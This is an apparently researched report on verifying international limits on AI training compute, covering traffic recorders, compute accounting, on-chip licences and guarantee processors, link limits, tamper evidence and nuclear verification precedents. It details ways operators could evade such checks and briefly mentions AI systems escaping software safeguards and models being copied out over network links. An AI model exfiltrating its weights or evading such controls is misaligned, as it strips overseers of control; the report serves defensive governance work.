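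All of these results concern inference. In training, each step begins with the weights from the previous one, so small differences accumulate. Shavit's test therefore passes a segment if the two sets of final weights are within an agreed distance of each other. This limit has to allow for the noise in honest training, but a looser limit makes it easier to forge a record. Shorter segments accumulate less noise, so they allow a tighter limit.

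### Recording traffic in and out

A verifier who wants to replay an inference job needs evidence that the operator has handed over the real questions and answers. Cankaya and colleagues propose placing a recording device on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. The device would hash all the traffic and send only the hashes to the verifier, while the operator kept the data. The verifier could later pick hashes at random and require the operator to supply the matching data for replay in a secure facility. If the operator had misreported 0.1% of the records, 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of exposing it, regardless of the amount of traffic.

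An operator might also hide information in the exact timing of messages or in unused parts of their address labels. The device would even out the timing and fill the unused parts with random values that both sides had helped generate. Neither side would have to trust a processor supplied by the other. An optical splitter would give the operator a copy of everything the device sent to the verifier, so the operator could confirm that only the hashes were getting out.

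The device is still a design, although Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months. It is meant to prevent an operator from sending a secretly trained model out of the building through the cables. It would not stop the training itself, and guards or cameras would have to prevent anyone from carrying the model out on a disk.

Devices on the links between chips could observe the training itself. Baker and colleagues list this as one of six ways to verify an agreement, but researchers have yet to work out how to confirm from the traffic between chips that a cluster ran only the declared job. The strongest versions of this method would also need new hardware next to the chips.

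### A jointly verified data centre

Re-running, snapshots and traffic records all require a place where the verifier can repeat secret work without learning the secrets. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, combines these ideas into a two-part proposal. States would install simple hardware built only for monitoring in their data centres. They would also create a separate data centre, checked by both sides, that could test the records without revealing their contents.

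Under the example agreement, hardware at the Texas site would record evidence of what the site's chips did. The American operator would later send encrypted records to the joint centre, which would rerun the segments chosen by China and report only whether the results matched the records. Chinese sites would follow the same process. Because the monitoring hardware has one narrow task, each side can examine its design much more thoroughly than that of an AI chip with billions of transistors.

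The Oxford report makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions, namely that developers can split training between small data centres at little cost, that algorithms improve quickly, and that the rules may cover secret military and intelligence work. Even so, Harack and colleagues judge that states could verify rules on data-centre computing after about five years of serious effort, though not today. This is an expert judgement about equipment that nobody has built yet. Researchers in this field also often work together, so agreement between their proposals is weaker evidence than agreement between independent teams would be. Aaron Scher and Miles Brundage, for example, helped write both the Oxford report and other proposals discussed here.

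### Accounting for every chip-hour

Confirming individual jobs is not enough if the operator can leave a job out of its declaration. The verifier therefore compares the declared work with everything the site could have done, a method known as compute accounting. In 30 days, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours. At 40% utilisation, that is about 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP, just enough for one threshold run. An operator might account for the month as follows:

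| Use | Chip-hours | Share | Possible check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering customers | 4,320,000 | 60% | Replay randomly chosen answers |
| Training small models | 1,800,000 | 25% | Repeat random segments |
| Climate simulation | 360,000 | 5% | Repeat part of the calculation |
| Idle or under repair | 360,000 | 5% | Compare with power readings |
| Unexplained | 360,000 | 5% | None |

At full speed, the unexplained hours could provide at most 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP a month. At that rate, the site would need almost eight months to complete a secret threshold run. If 50 such sites each left 5% unexplained and pooled those hours, they could do up to 6.5 × 10^25 FLOP in a month. To rule out a secret threshold run across all 50 sites, the verifier would have to account for more than 99% of the chip-hours. The operator would also need to keep records of small training runs that the example agreement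 doesn't require it to declare.

Even with a complete list, an operator may be able to hide spare capacity, because the verifier has to judge how long each job should have taken. If an operator claims that its chips achieve 30% utilisation when they achieve 40%, it can finish the declared work in three-quarters of the time and use the rest for something else. Baker and colleagues say that estimating the best achievable utilisation, and the power readings that should accompany it, is an unsolved problem.

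Some legitimate training also repeats calculations. To save memory, developers often discard the intermediate results of the forward pass and compute them again when they need them. Since the backward pass takes twice as many operations as the forward pass, one extra forward pass increases the total by a third. A run that takes 10^25 FLOP without recomputation would take 1.33 × 10^25 FLOP with it. An operator that falsely claimed to be recomputing could hide a quarter of its declared compute. The parties would need to agree on whether recomputation counts towards the threshold, and the verifier would have to check the program as well as its results.

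### Reinforcement learning and heavy inference

The example agreement counts compute used for training, but a growing part of model development looks like inference when measured from outside the chip. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, such as solving a maths problem, many times. A program grades the attempts, and the developer trains the model to favour whatever worked. Producing the attempts is ordinary inference and can take most of the compute.

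Suppose a developer uses 10^25 FLOP for reinforcement learning and spends 80% of it producing attempts at tasks. If the parties count only the compute used to update the weights, the run appears to use 2 × 10^24 FLOP, a fifth of its real size. The chips that produce the attempts need new weights only occasionally, so limits on traffic between groups of chips would hinder them less than they hinder ordinary training. Long periods of inference between updates could also weaken the rhythm that Kimpson and colleagues look for.

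The parties could count the attempts as part of the training run, but the verifier would then need to know which outputs the developer later trained on. One safeguard against forged records is to make developers commit to their training data before they start, but Shavit notes that in reinforcement learning the data don't exist yet. The methods for checking inference might help, because the verifier could replay a sample of the attempts and confirm that the declared model produced them.

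A training threshold also does not cover the abilities that a finished model gains from longer inference or from many copies working together. Covering them would require a limit on inference, which Scher and Thiergart consider difficult because the verifier would need to know about every running copy. They suggest keeping a model's weights inside a closely monitored data centre. Slow connections would not be enough to keep the weights there. At 0.16 gigabits per second, the rate assumed earlier for a group of 128 chips answering customers, a 200-gigabyte model could be sent out in less than three hours. The verifier would have to check the traffic's content as well as its volume.

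## Building the checks into the chip

Power sensors and traffic recorders sit outside the chip and give only indirect evidence of what it is doing. A more direct approach is to have the chip measure its own work, or stop once it has done as much as the agreement allows. Researchers call such functions hardware-enabled mechanisms, a term that covers anything built into or attached to a chip that reports on or limits its use. Of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, four include on-chip verification mechanisms, four include switches for turning chips off, and three include licences that a chip needs to keep working.

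### What chips already contain

Nvidia's H100 chip already has counters for arithmetic operations, instructions, memory accesses, traffic on its links and power use, according to Ansari. Nvidia designed these performance counters for debugging, so it had little reason to protect them from the chip's owner. Anyone who controls the firmware, the low-level code that runs the chip's components, can access the readings.

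Many chips also use secure boot, which checks the firmware at startup and runs it only if it carries the manufacturer's signature. Some chips also reject older versions, whose flaws may be public. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) warns that someone with physical access can sometimes disturb a chip during the check so that it accepts unsigned code.

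The third feature is confidential computing, which protects a customer's program and data on a rented server and produces an attestation of the software loaded there. EQTY Lab and Mithril Security are using it to record how developers train their models. Keys in the hardware sign a record of the software that starts on the machine, and a temporary key signs the code and data that the developer loads later. An auditor who receives the full logs can check them against the signatures. But in April 2025, Nvidia's version worked only within a single server. An operator could also run other software without this protection, and the signed record would not show it.

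These features protect customers from hackers and from the company that rents out the server. Under an arms agreement, the potential attacker is the chip's owner, who can work on the chip in private for years. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) adds that commercial designers prepare for weaker attackers than states and cut back on security testing to release products sooner. Their customers can rarely judge how secure the products are.

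### Adapting the counters

The cheapest way to meter a chip is to use its existing counters and add logic that compares them with a limit. James Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes how signed licences could set this limit. A regulator sends the chip's owner a small file that identifies one chip, sets how many clock cycles it may run and includes an ID number for the licence. The chip checks the signature, confirms that it has not used that ID before and adds the cycles to its allowance. The allowance falls as the chip runs, and at zero the chip stops until it receives another licence. Researchers call this offline licensing because the owner can deliver the file by any route, including to a site with no internet connection.

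Licences have to be short if the parties want to be able to stop a suspicious run. Under the example agreement, a threshold run on 10,000 H100s would take 29 days, so a 30-day licence would cover all of it. A seven-day licence would run out about a quarter of the way through. Even then, an operator could leave chips idle and save their cycles for later, so the verifier would need to know how much allowance each site had left.

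A licence also limits only the computation of a single chip, and a training run can use thousands of chips. If 10,000 chips each have an allowance of 10^21 FLOP, they can together perform 10^25 FLOP, either in one large run or in thousands of small ones. The authority would have to add up the allowances and use other evidence, such as the traffic between chips, to find out how the operator had combined the chips.

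This design needs little or no new silicon, but Ansari considers it the weakest of the three main metering designs against a determined opponent. An owner who gets past secure boot can change the counter and the rule that stops the chip. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also lists forged licences as a key risk. Ansari would use adapted counters first for domestic regulation, where cloud companies generally cooperate.

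### Thousands of locks on one chip

In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes replacing the single meter with thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Each block enables a simple but essential part of the chip, such as an adder or a switch that routes data, only while the block has a valid licence.

When the chip starts, every block has an allowance of zero. Each block generates a random number and sends it to the authority, which returns a signed licence for that number. The block checks the signature, adds to its allowance, and then subtracts one for each operation it permits. As in an attestation, using a new number each time prevents the owner from reusing an old reply. The chip contains only the public key needed to check signatures, so taking the chip apart would not reveal the private key needed to sign new licences.

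The blocks would take up little space. Petrie estimates that a circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, or roughly 40,000 transistors at four per gate with some rounding up. For 10,000 blocks on an H100,

10,000 × 40,000 ÷ 80 billion = 0.005, or 0.5%

The arithmetic is correct, but it gives the blocks' share of the chip's transistors, which Petrie treats as their share of its area. The two shares would be equal only if transistors were packed as densely in the blocks as in the rest of the chip. The figure also leaves out the wiring that carries random numbers and licences to and from the blocks.

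Running the system would take more work than the chip area suggests. Petrie assumes two licences a day for each block when estimating the chance of a repeated random number. At that rate, a million chips with 10,000 blocks each would need 20 billion licences a day, or about 230,000 a second, so the authority's secret keys would be in constant use. Every restart would also require new licences, because the blocks lose their allowance when the power goes off.

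To unlock a chip, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits they control. The authority's keys are an easier target. A thief who copied them could license any chip, and someone who destroyed every copy would disable all the chips permanently. Petrie suggests keeping backups in several countries, using different keys for different batches of chips and requiring several parties to sign together. He also recommends licences that last for days, so that a broken connection does not stop a data centre.

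Even with secure keys, a verifier could use the blocks to confirm that somebody authorised a certain number of operations, but not whether those operations were used to train a model or answer customers. Petrie leaves open how the authority would decide which chips to license.

### A processor that supervises the chip

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, would let the verifier set rules about the computations a chip runs. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a sealed enclosure containing the AI chip, its memory and a second, much simpler chip called a guarantee processor. In the most secure version, all data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can read, encrypt or block it. The owner could keep the model secret and still give the verifier a signed statement that a job followed the rules.

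Petrie and Aarne explain how these processors could count the FLOP used to train a model across many chips. Each processor keeps a list with a separate entry for every chip that contributed to its data, and sends the list with any results. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs another 1,000 and sends its result back. If the chips sent only a running total, A would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, counting its own operations twice. With separate entries, A records 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B, for a correct total of 3,000. A list covering a million chips would take only about 30 megabytes.

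When the operator exports a finished model, the list shows how much computation went into it. The example agreement limits this amount, which neither licences nor security blocks can measure.

An operator might try to reset the count by exporting a half-trained model and bringing it back as ordinary data. To prevent this, the processors could accept large amounts of data only if an auditor had approved the data or a public record showed that it was several months old. With a three-month delay, an operator who divided a run of 10^26 FLOP into ten parts would have to wait nine times, or 27 months. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge a possible gap for work whose results never leave the chip, such as failed attempts in reinforcement learning.

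The list is only as accurate as each chip's own count. The guarantee processor could take that count from the performance counters, but those are the part of the system that an owner can most easily falsify. Petrie and Aarne would rather have the processor repeat a random sample of the AI chip's calculations. For Nvidia's Blackwell generation, they suggest a guarantee processor with about 1/192 of the AI chip's computing power.

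Encryption would be one of the main running costs. Petrie and Aarne assume 75 operations per byte and compare the total with an H100's capacity of 1.98 × 10^15 simple integer operations a second:

| Data encrypted | Speed | Share of the chip's capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Connection to the wider network (PCIe) | 128 GB/s | 0.5% |
| Fast links to nearby chips (NVLink) | 900 GB/s | 3% |
| Traffic to and from memory | 3,000 GB/s | 11% |

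Their printed formula for PCIe mistakenly uses the memory speed, but the 0.5% result is correct for 128 GB/s. They guess that developers would normally tolerate a 1–2% cost increase, or 5% if regulations required it. Encrypting the fast links could therefore be too expensive for voluntary use unless dedicated circuits did it more efficiently.

Ansari's main concern is that flexHEG has a single point of failure. Anyone who defeated the guarantee processor or opened the enclosure undetected could falsify all of the processor's reports. The effect of passing all of a chip's data through a second processor is also unknown. Verification alone would require only a tamper-evident enclosure, which shows that someone has interfered. To guarantee that a chip will obey a rule in future, the enclosure would also have to disable the chip before an intruder could remove the controls.

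### Limiting the links between chips

Five of the eight proposals limit how fast chips can exchange data. Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors divide a site's chips into groups with slow cables between them, but the operator might add faster cables after the inspectors left. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, suggest using encryption to control which chips can work together.

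With guarantee processors, the operator would first declare which chips it wanted to connect. Each processor would create a temporary key for the data it sends and share that key only with approved chips. An unapproved chip connected later would receive data it could not read. The authority could also limit the connection's speed when approving it, and would have a record of which chips were working together.

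A slow link would delay training far more than it would delay answers to customers. For the earlier model with 100 billion weights, each set of changes takes up 200 gigabytes. Chips connected at 900 gigabytes a second can exchange those changes in about 0.2 seconds, but over a link of 1 gigabit (0.125 gigabytes) a second, the exchange takes almost 27 minutes. A 1,000-token answer to a customer, at 200 bytes per token, would cross that link in less than two milliseconds.

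The table shows how the speed of the link out of each group would affect the example agreement's threshold run. It assumes that a training step takes ten seconds of computing and that the chips can compute and send data at the same time.

| Link out of each group | Time to send 200 GB | Threshold run with ordinary training | Threshold run with 100 times less traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 gigabits/s | 10 seconds | 29 days | 29 days |
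| 10 gigabits/s | 2.7 minutes | 1.3 years | 29 days |
| 1 gigabit/s | 27 minutes | 12.7 years | 46 days |
| 0.16 gigabits/s | 2.8 hours | 79 years | 290 days |

Against ordinary training, a limit of 1 gigabit a second works very well. The last column uses the hundredfold reduction that Google DeepMind reported for Streaming DiLoCo, and there the same limit adds only 17 days. The link stops slowing training altogether once

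computing time between exchanges ≥ size of exchange ÷ link speed

At 1 gigabit a second, that means sharing the full set of changes no more than once every 160 steps. If developers could do this at the scale of a threshold run without making the model worse, the limit would no longer delay them. A limit of 0.16 gigabits a second would still cause a long delay, but would leave no spare capacity for a group of 128 chips serving customers at the rate assumed earlier.

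The parties could also make the groups smaller. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory, enough to run the 200-gigabyte model. Training it with a common method takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, or 1.6 terabytes in total, so the group could not hold a full training copy. But operators would need larger groups to run larger models, and those groups would also have enough memory to train the smaller one.

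### What researchers have tested

There is much less experimental evidence for these designs than for detecting training from power readings. In April 2026, Ansari classified on-chip metering as "requires R&D", meaning that it is technically plausible but has no working prototype. Petrie's security blocks have been designed but not built.

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues reported in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2024) that a team was building an early FlexHEG prototype from off-the-shelf parts for under $5,000 per unit, without trying to meet all of the proposal's security requirements. In 2025, Petrie and Aarne mentioned a prototype that uses high-resolution power measurements. These can help identify a chip's work, but they do not test the central idea of passing the chip's data through a guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a working version of the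 full system would cost $10 million to $100 million to develop.

Princeton researchers Ma and Forzani (2026) tested a way to slow a chip instead of stopping it. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, they simulated an Nvidia A100, the generation before the H100, and restricted resources in its memory system. Cutting one to an eighth of its normal level reduced performance by up to 80%. The controls would need fewer than about 10,000 flip-flops, circuits that each store one bit. The simulated chip settled at its new speed within 80,000 clock cycles, less than a tenth of a millisecond.

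Each restriction slowed a different kind of work. Adding delay to the chip's shared cache cut the speed of generating answers by 80% but hardly affected the processing of prompts. Shrinking the cache mainly slowed prompt processing instead. An authority could therefore choose a penalty that left some work almost untouched. But Ma and Forzani intend the controls mainly as a defence against AI systems that escape software safeguards, and they simulated only inference. If training also slowed by 80%, a 29-day run would take 145 days.

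### Waiting for new chips or changing old ones

Building a mechanism into the chip gives it the best access to data and makes it hard to remove, but it would take years. Petrie and Aarne estimate one to four years to change the leading designs, then another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to displace the old ones in frontier development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day a manufacturer starts work. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) proposes improving security in stages. Manufacturers would first make chips tamper-evident, which suits places that inspectors can visit occasionally, and work towards tamper-proof designs in later generations.

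Retrofitting could be faster. Petrie and Aarne think the most promising place for a guarantee processor is the network card, which connects a server to the rest of the data centre. The card can read the chip's memory and handles much less data than the fast links, and Amazon already fits its own network cards to Nvidia systems. But data that chips exchange directly over the fast links does not pass through the card, so the verifier would have to treat all the chips connected that way as one unit. An owner could also detach an added component more easily than one inside the chip, so the whole unit would need a secure enclosure.

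Firmware updates could add the checks to existing chips without new parts, but secure boot requires the manufacturer's signature on each update. A treaty would therefore depend on Nvidia for American chips and on Huawei for many Chinese ones. Software is the easiest to install, but it can only report on work, not prevent the owner from running something else.

None of these options would cover every chip already sold. Aarne and Petrie propose registering the chips that lack a mechanism and trying to prevent secret stockpiling. Koopmanschap and Barten propose monitoring such chips from outside where possible. Where outside monitoring was not convincing enough, the operator would turn the chips off and the verifier would keep checking that they were off.

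*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that regulators can begin with new chips because the uncontrolled share of the world's compute will shrink as those chips spread. Petrie and Aarne cite an Epoch AI estimate that Nvidia's installed computing power doubles every ten months. If total compute grew at that rate and every new chip had a mechanism, the older chips without one would provide about 8% of the total after three years.

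However, old chips without the checks would still work, as they would under a register that covers only new chips. Even if the parties supervised 99% of the current stock of roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, the remaining 200,000 would be enough for 20 threshold runs at once.

### Who controls the switch

In *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls*, Vipra fears that governments would use these mechanisms beyond their original purpose. Police forces have acquired facial recognition to find missing children and then used it for mass surveillance. A government that could monitor and stop AI chips might likewise use that power against commercial rivals or any computing it found inconvenient. Chip companies could gain power too, because temporary licences would let them control how customers used chips they had already bought.

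Defenders of flexHEG propose several safeguards. Petrie and colleagues would publish the design and prevent the guarantee processor from sending out information without the owner's permission. Changes to its rules would need signatures from several parties. If an owner rejected new rules, the chip could always return to a basic set, which might limit how many chips can be connected. This would protect the owner from ever stricter rules, but Petrie and Aarne concede that the authority could not fix a security flaw in the basic set without the owner's cooperation.

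Joint signatures work poorly when there are only two parties. If both the United States and China had to sign every licence, either could shut down the other's chips by withholding its signature. If one signature were enough, each government could license its own chips and the system would restrain neither. A rule requiring three signatures out of five would avoid both problems, but the two governments would have to agree on three other signatories.

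They could also leave out the switch. The example agreement requires large training runs to be declared and monitored but does not require blocking them, so a guarantee processor that only measured and reported would be enough. Leaving out the switch would remove the intended means of remote shutdown, although each side would still have to trust that the hardware contained no hidden switch.

Vipra doubts that this trust is possible when one country controls the technology. The United States could make some chips without the monitoring function, or keep a secret way into the others. Aarne and Petrie accept that such fears have precedents, since many people have suspected the US National Security Agency of weakening two encryption standards. Publishing a design helps, but experts can miss a subtle flaw. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival states design the components together and justify each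 choice to one another.

Another option is to put two guarantee processors in each enclosure, one from each side, and stop the chip if their results differ. Neither country could then falsify a result alone. Aarne and Petrie suggest this might raise the extra cost from 5% to 10% of the chip's price. It would also bring back the problem of remote shutdown, because a government that could interfere with its own processor could stop the other side's chips by making the results differ.

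Vipra also expects controls that Washington imposes to encourage other countries to build chips without American technology. The Chip Security Act would be an early test of this. The committee version that Rehman quotes gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism for exported chips, "using techniques that are feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment. Nobody has yet built security blocks or guarantee processors for a data-centre chip, so the department is unlikely to demand them under that wording. But if China regards even a location check as a backdoor, it will have another reason to buy from Huawei, and Washington cannot require Huawei's chips to carry any mechanism.

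## Trusting the equipment without exposing secrets

Most of the checks described so far rely on equipment in a building that the inspected party controls. Suppose China installs a power meter at the Texas site under the example agreement. American technicians could feed it a false signal, so China needs to know the readings are genuine. The United States worries that the meter might record details the agreement doesn't cover, or contain a hidden transmitter.

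China would trust a meter that its own engineers had built and guarded, and the United States would trust one that never left American hands. It is difficult to satisfy both with the same device because a measure that reassures one side can alarm the other. If the meter encrypted its readings, the Americans could not alter them, but they could not see what they were sending to Beijing either. It is better for the meter to sign its readings and send them unencrypted, so that the Americans can read them first and China can detect any change. Protecting the meter and the signing key inside it is harder than protecting the readings.

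### Why a state is harder to stop than a smuggler

A smuggler who wants to defeat a chip's controls has to make a profit. He buys his tools on the open market, and every H100 he ruins while practising costs him about $31,000 at the 2025 price. A state can spend far more than a chip is worth and practise for years on hundreds of identical chips. It also runs customs and the police, and can order its own manufacturers to help.

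Ansari divides attackers into three groups and suggests a different goal for the protection in each case:

| Attacker | Realistic methods | What the protection should achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Company avoiding fees or reports | Changing weakly protected firmware, disguising workloads | Make cheating cost more than complying |
| Well-funded group without state backing | Physical attacks on selected chips, using commercial equipment | Make cheating cost more than complying |
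| State | Specialist chip laboratories, interference with design or production | Leave evidence that inspectors can find |

The security features in today's AI chips mainly constrain the companies. Ansari also doubts that Petrie's small security blocks have enough room for defences against attackers who measure a circuit's power use or disturb its voltage.

A specialist laboratory can open a chip and alter its circuits, but Ansari considers it economically implausible, even for a state, to do this to thousands of chips, and the example agreement's threshold run needs 10,000. Interference at the design stage or in the factory is more serious because a single change then appears in every chip of a production run. Seals on the finished chips would not reveal the change, since nobody would have had to open them.

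### Making interference visible

Tamper evidence is a lower standard than tamper-proofing, because the device only has to show that someone attacked it rather than resist every method a state might invent during its working life. CNAS would start with this lower standard, and Ansari considers it the right goal against a state, comparing it to the IAEA's approach in nuclear plants.

The simplest tool is a seal across a door or the lid of a case. Inspectors photograph the seal's random surface pattern when they attach it and check it against the photograph when they return. An enclosure can also surround the device with fine wiring. Cutting the wiring breaks a circuit, and the device then erases its secret key so that it can't sign any more readings.

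Tamper evidence can be useful even if inspectors often miss it. Suppose a state has altered 10,000 of its million registered chips, or 1%, and inspectors examine chips at random. For a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip,

checks needed ≈ 3 ÷ (share of chips altered × chance of recognising an altered chip)

If inspectors always recognise tampering, they need about 300 checks, the same number as in the search for missing chips. They need about 600 if they recognise it half the time, and 3,000 if they recognise it one time in ten. But if the state finds a method that leaves no trace, checking more chips won't help.

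Inspectors also have to return soon enough to catch tampering. A broken seal could go unnoticed throughout a 29-day training run if they examine it only once a year. An enclosure that stops signing when someone opens it could alert them the same day, unless someone had already copied its key.

Seals can also break by accident. If accidents broke the seals on 0.5% of 10,000 units each year, inspectors would find about one such break a week, and a cheat could claim that a deliberate break was also an accident. The parties would need to agree in advance how to respond to broken seals, for example by requiring that any affected chip stay off until both sides have examined it.

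### Opening some devices and installing others

Seals protect a device after installation, but they don't reveal what its maker put inside. Both sides can examine the design together, but this works only if their experts can recognise a hidden flaw. They must then confirm that the finished devices match the design.

Random selection helps the Americans check equipment that China supplies. Suppose China delivers 20 supposedly identical meters for one position in the Texas data centre. The Americans choose one at random to install and take the other 19 apart. If China has doctored one meter, it has a 5% chance of being installed. Doctoring all 20 would guarantee that a doctored meter is installed, but the Americans would then open 19 others and have a good chance of noticing.

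This is affordable for a cheap meter but not for an AI chip. Protecting 10,000 H100s in the same way would mean destroying 190,000 others, worth about $5.9 billion. A verifier could instead destroy a random sample of 300 from a large production run, at a cost of about $9.3 million. That sample would probably reveal a change affecting 1% of the chips, but would almost certainly miss a change to a single chip. Missing one altered chip matters more to the inspected party than to the verifier, because a spy may need only one device in the right room, while hiding a large training run requires thousands.

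Taking apart a device as complicated as an AI chip also reveals less, so some researchers try to limit which parts both sides have to trust. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a working paper, proposes a system that technicians could quickly add to existing data centres. According to the version posted as *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, both sides would need to trust only analogue components that they can inspect. An analogue component, such as an optical splitter, responds directly to a physical signal and runs no program that could contain hidden instructions.

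The system would still need ordinary processors to check the operator's records, but neither side would have to trust any single one. Several would repeat the same calculation, so a false result would show up as a disagreement between them. To protect the operator's secrets, the system would release its findings only in a format both sides had agreed on in advance. The proposal assumes that guards and physical monitoring can stop information from leaving by any other route. Baker and colleagues include analogue sensors attached to chips among their more than 20 mechanisms, but these sensors also need further development.

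### Checking a warhead without seeing its design

Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem for decades. In the 1980s, American and Soviet negotiators wanted to ban intermediate-range missiles while keeping the designs of permitted missiles secret. The United States proposed a sensor for the exit of a missile factory that could show whether a departing missile was banned without revealing technical details of the permitted ones. The two countries signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 1987.

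Warheads are harder to check because the radiation that identifies one can also reveal how it works. An information barrier between the measuring instrument and the inspector lets only a limited result through. In the template method, which US national laboratories developed, inspectors compare each warhead with a "golden copy" that they believe is genuine. The warhead passes if its measurements match those of the copy. The inspectors never see the measurements in detail.

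*Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) reports an experiment with such a barrier. Some materials absorb neutrons strongly at particular energies, known as resonances. A full record of which neutrons pass through a warhead would contain so much information that its owner could hardly prove it revealed no secrets. The device instead uses the neutrons' travel times to select certain energies, and outputs only counts of how many arrive at resonant and non-resonant energies. It contains no digital logic or software, so neither side has to check a processor for hidden functions.

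The result is reliable only if the golden copy is genuine. If the inspected party supplied a dummy instead, later dummies would match it and pass. Inspectors have to rely on how they obtained the copy, for instance by choosing a missile already on duty and taking its warhead.

Chips are easier to check than nuclear warheads in some ways. Inspectors can take apart a random sample of chips, while no nuclear state would let a rival dismantle its warheads. A chip's design is valuable, but it does not reveal how to build a nuclear weapon. However, a warhead stays the same after the inspectors leave, while an operator can give a chip a different job within seconds. AI checks therefore have to continue day after day, and the secrets they must protect, such as model weights and training data, are inside the computations they are checking.

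In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) concludes that, with enough preparation, using chips to verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI training would be no harder than problems states have already managed. Almost every state has disclosed the locations of its nuclear energy facilities. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were and let inspectors work near sensitive equipment. Baker's rough estimates suggest that inspecting chips in data centres would cost about the same as nuclear non-proliferation inspections, or less.

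But the preparation that Baker calls for includes inventing secure, affordable inspection methods that protect privacy. The nuclear record shows that states may accept such methods once they exist, but engineers may not be able to build them for AI. The work could also be slow. Daley notes that the Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later became part of the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. That is about four times as long as Harack and colleagues allow for data-centre checks.

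### When openness weakens the inspected state

Equipment that works as intended may still reveal too much to the verifier. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, consider this the main obstacle to arms control. Fear of secret cheating alone cannot explain why agreements are so rare, because a state could prove its compliance by letting inspectors go everywhere. States refuse because the inspectors might also learn where to attack or which forces are weak. A deal has to be transparent enough to deter cheating, but secure enough that the verifier would not rather break it and exploit what it has learned by attacking or building more weapons.

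Coe and Vaynman's model can put a number on the transparency requirement. Leaving out their discount for future gains, a deal deters secret arming if

[p + d × (1 − p)] × L ≥ p × G − c

Here p is the chance that the attempt succeeds in one period, and d is the chance that the verifier detects an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. L is the benefit from the deal that the cheat would lose, G is the gain from success and c is the cost of trying. The table uses invented values, with L = 20 and c = 2.

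| Case | Chance of success per period | Gain from success | Detection rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10% | 100 | 33% |
| Larger gain | 10% | 150 | 61% |
| Faster arming | 20% | 100 | 88% |

Both changes could apply to AI. A state can finish the example agreement's threshold run in a month, and it may expect a great advantage from a more capable system.

The security requirement limits how much the verifier can see. More access makes an attack more attractive to the verifier, and beyond some level it would gain more by attacking than by keeping the deal. If deterring cheating requires access beyond that level, no agreement is possible.

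In the model, however, if monitoring revealed nothing of military value, the two states could always reach a deal, no matter how tempting it was to cheat, because they could increase access until cheating was no longer worthwhile. This is a strong argument for trying to build information barriers for AI. But the model assumes that monitoring costs almost nothing and never raises false alarms. Coe and Vaynman say that small departures from these assumptions would not change their main results, but the AI checks proposed so far may depart from them by a lot.

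Iraq, their best-known historical case, shows that a state that refuses an inspection is not necessarily cheating. By 1996 it had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes, but it kept blocking inspectors from Saddam Hussein's palaces and his Special Security Office. The office was responsible both for hiding the weapons programmes and for protecting Saddam, whom the United States was trying to overthrow, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq still had something to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003.

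Inspections can also expose weakness. In 1932 the British Admiralty opposed them partly because some of its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, and Britain's safety depended on other countries not knowing. A detailed chip inventory could similarly expose a state that has less computing capacity than its rivals believe. The great powers did agree to limit battleships, which spies could watch in the shipyards without inspections.

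The INF negotiations show that states can sometimes ease the trade-off between verification and secrecy. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised that it could not accept them at its own sites. Talks progressed after the Americans limited their proposal to one production facility and devised the sensor for its exit. Soviet leaders also came to believe that their military's secrecy mostly hid waste and incompetence. How severe the trade-off was therefore depended on both the equipment and what leaders thought was worth hiding.

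A neutral inspector could in principle see everything and report only whether a state had complied. But both sides would have to believe that the inspector was impartial and that no intelligence service had infiltrated its staff. The Iraqi case gives them reason to suspect infiltration.

### From three or seven inspections to AI

A dispute in 1963 shows how hard it can be to agree on how much access to allow. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, so a complete test ban needed intrusive inspections of suspicious sites. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three a year, while the United States wanted seven. They also disagreed about procedures and treaty language. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

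Daley observes that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. Suppose that 50 unexplained tremors occurred each year, one of them a secret test, and inspectors chose sites at random. Three inspections would have a 6% chance of reaching the test, and seven would have a 14% chance. Both chances are low, and each extra visit would have given the inspectors another opportunity to spy.

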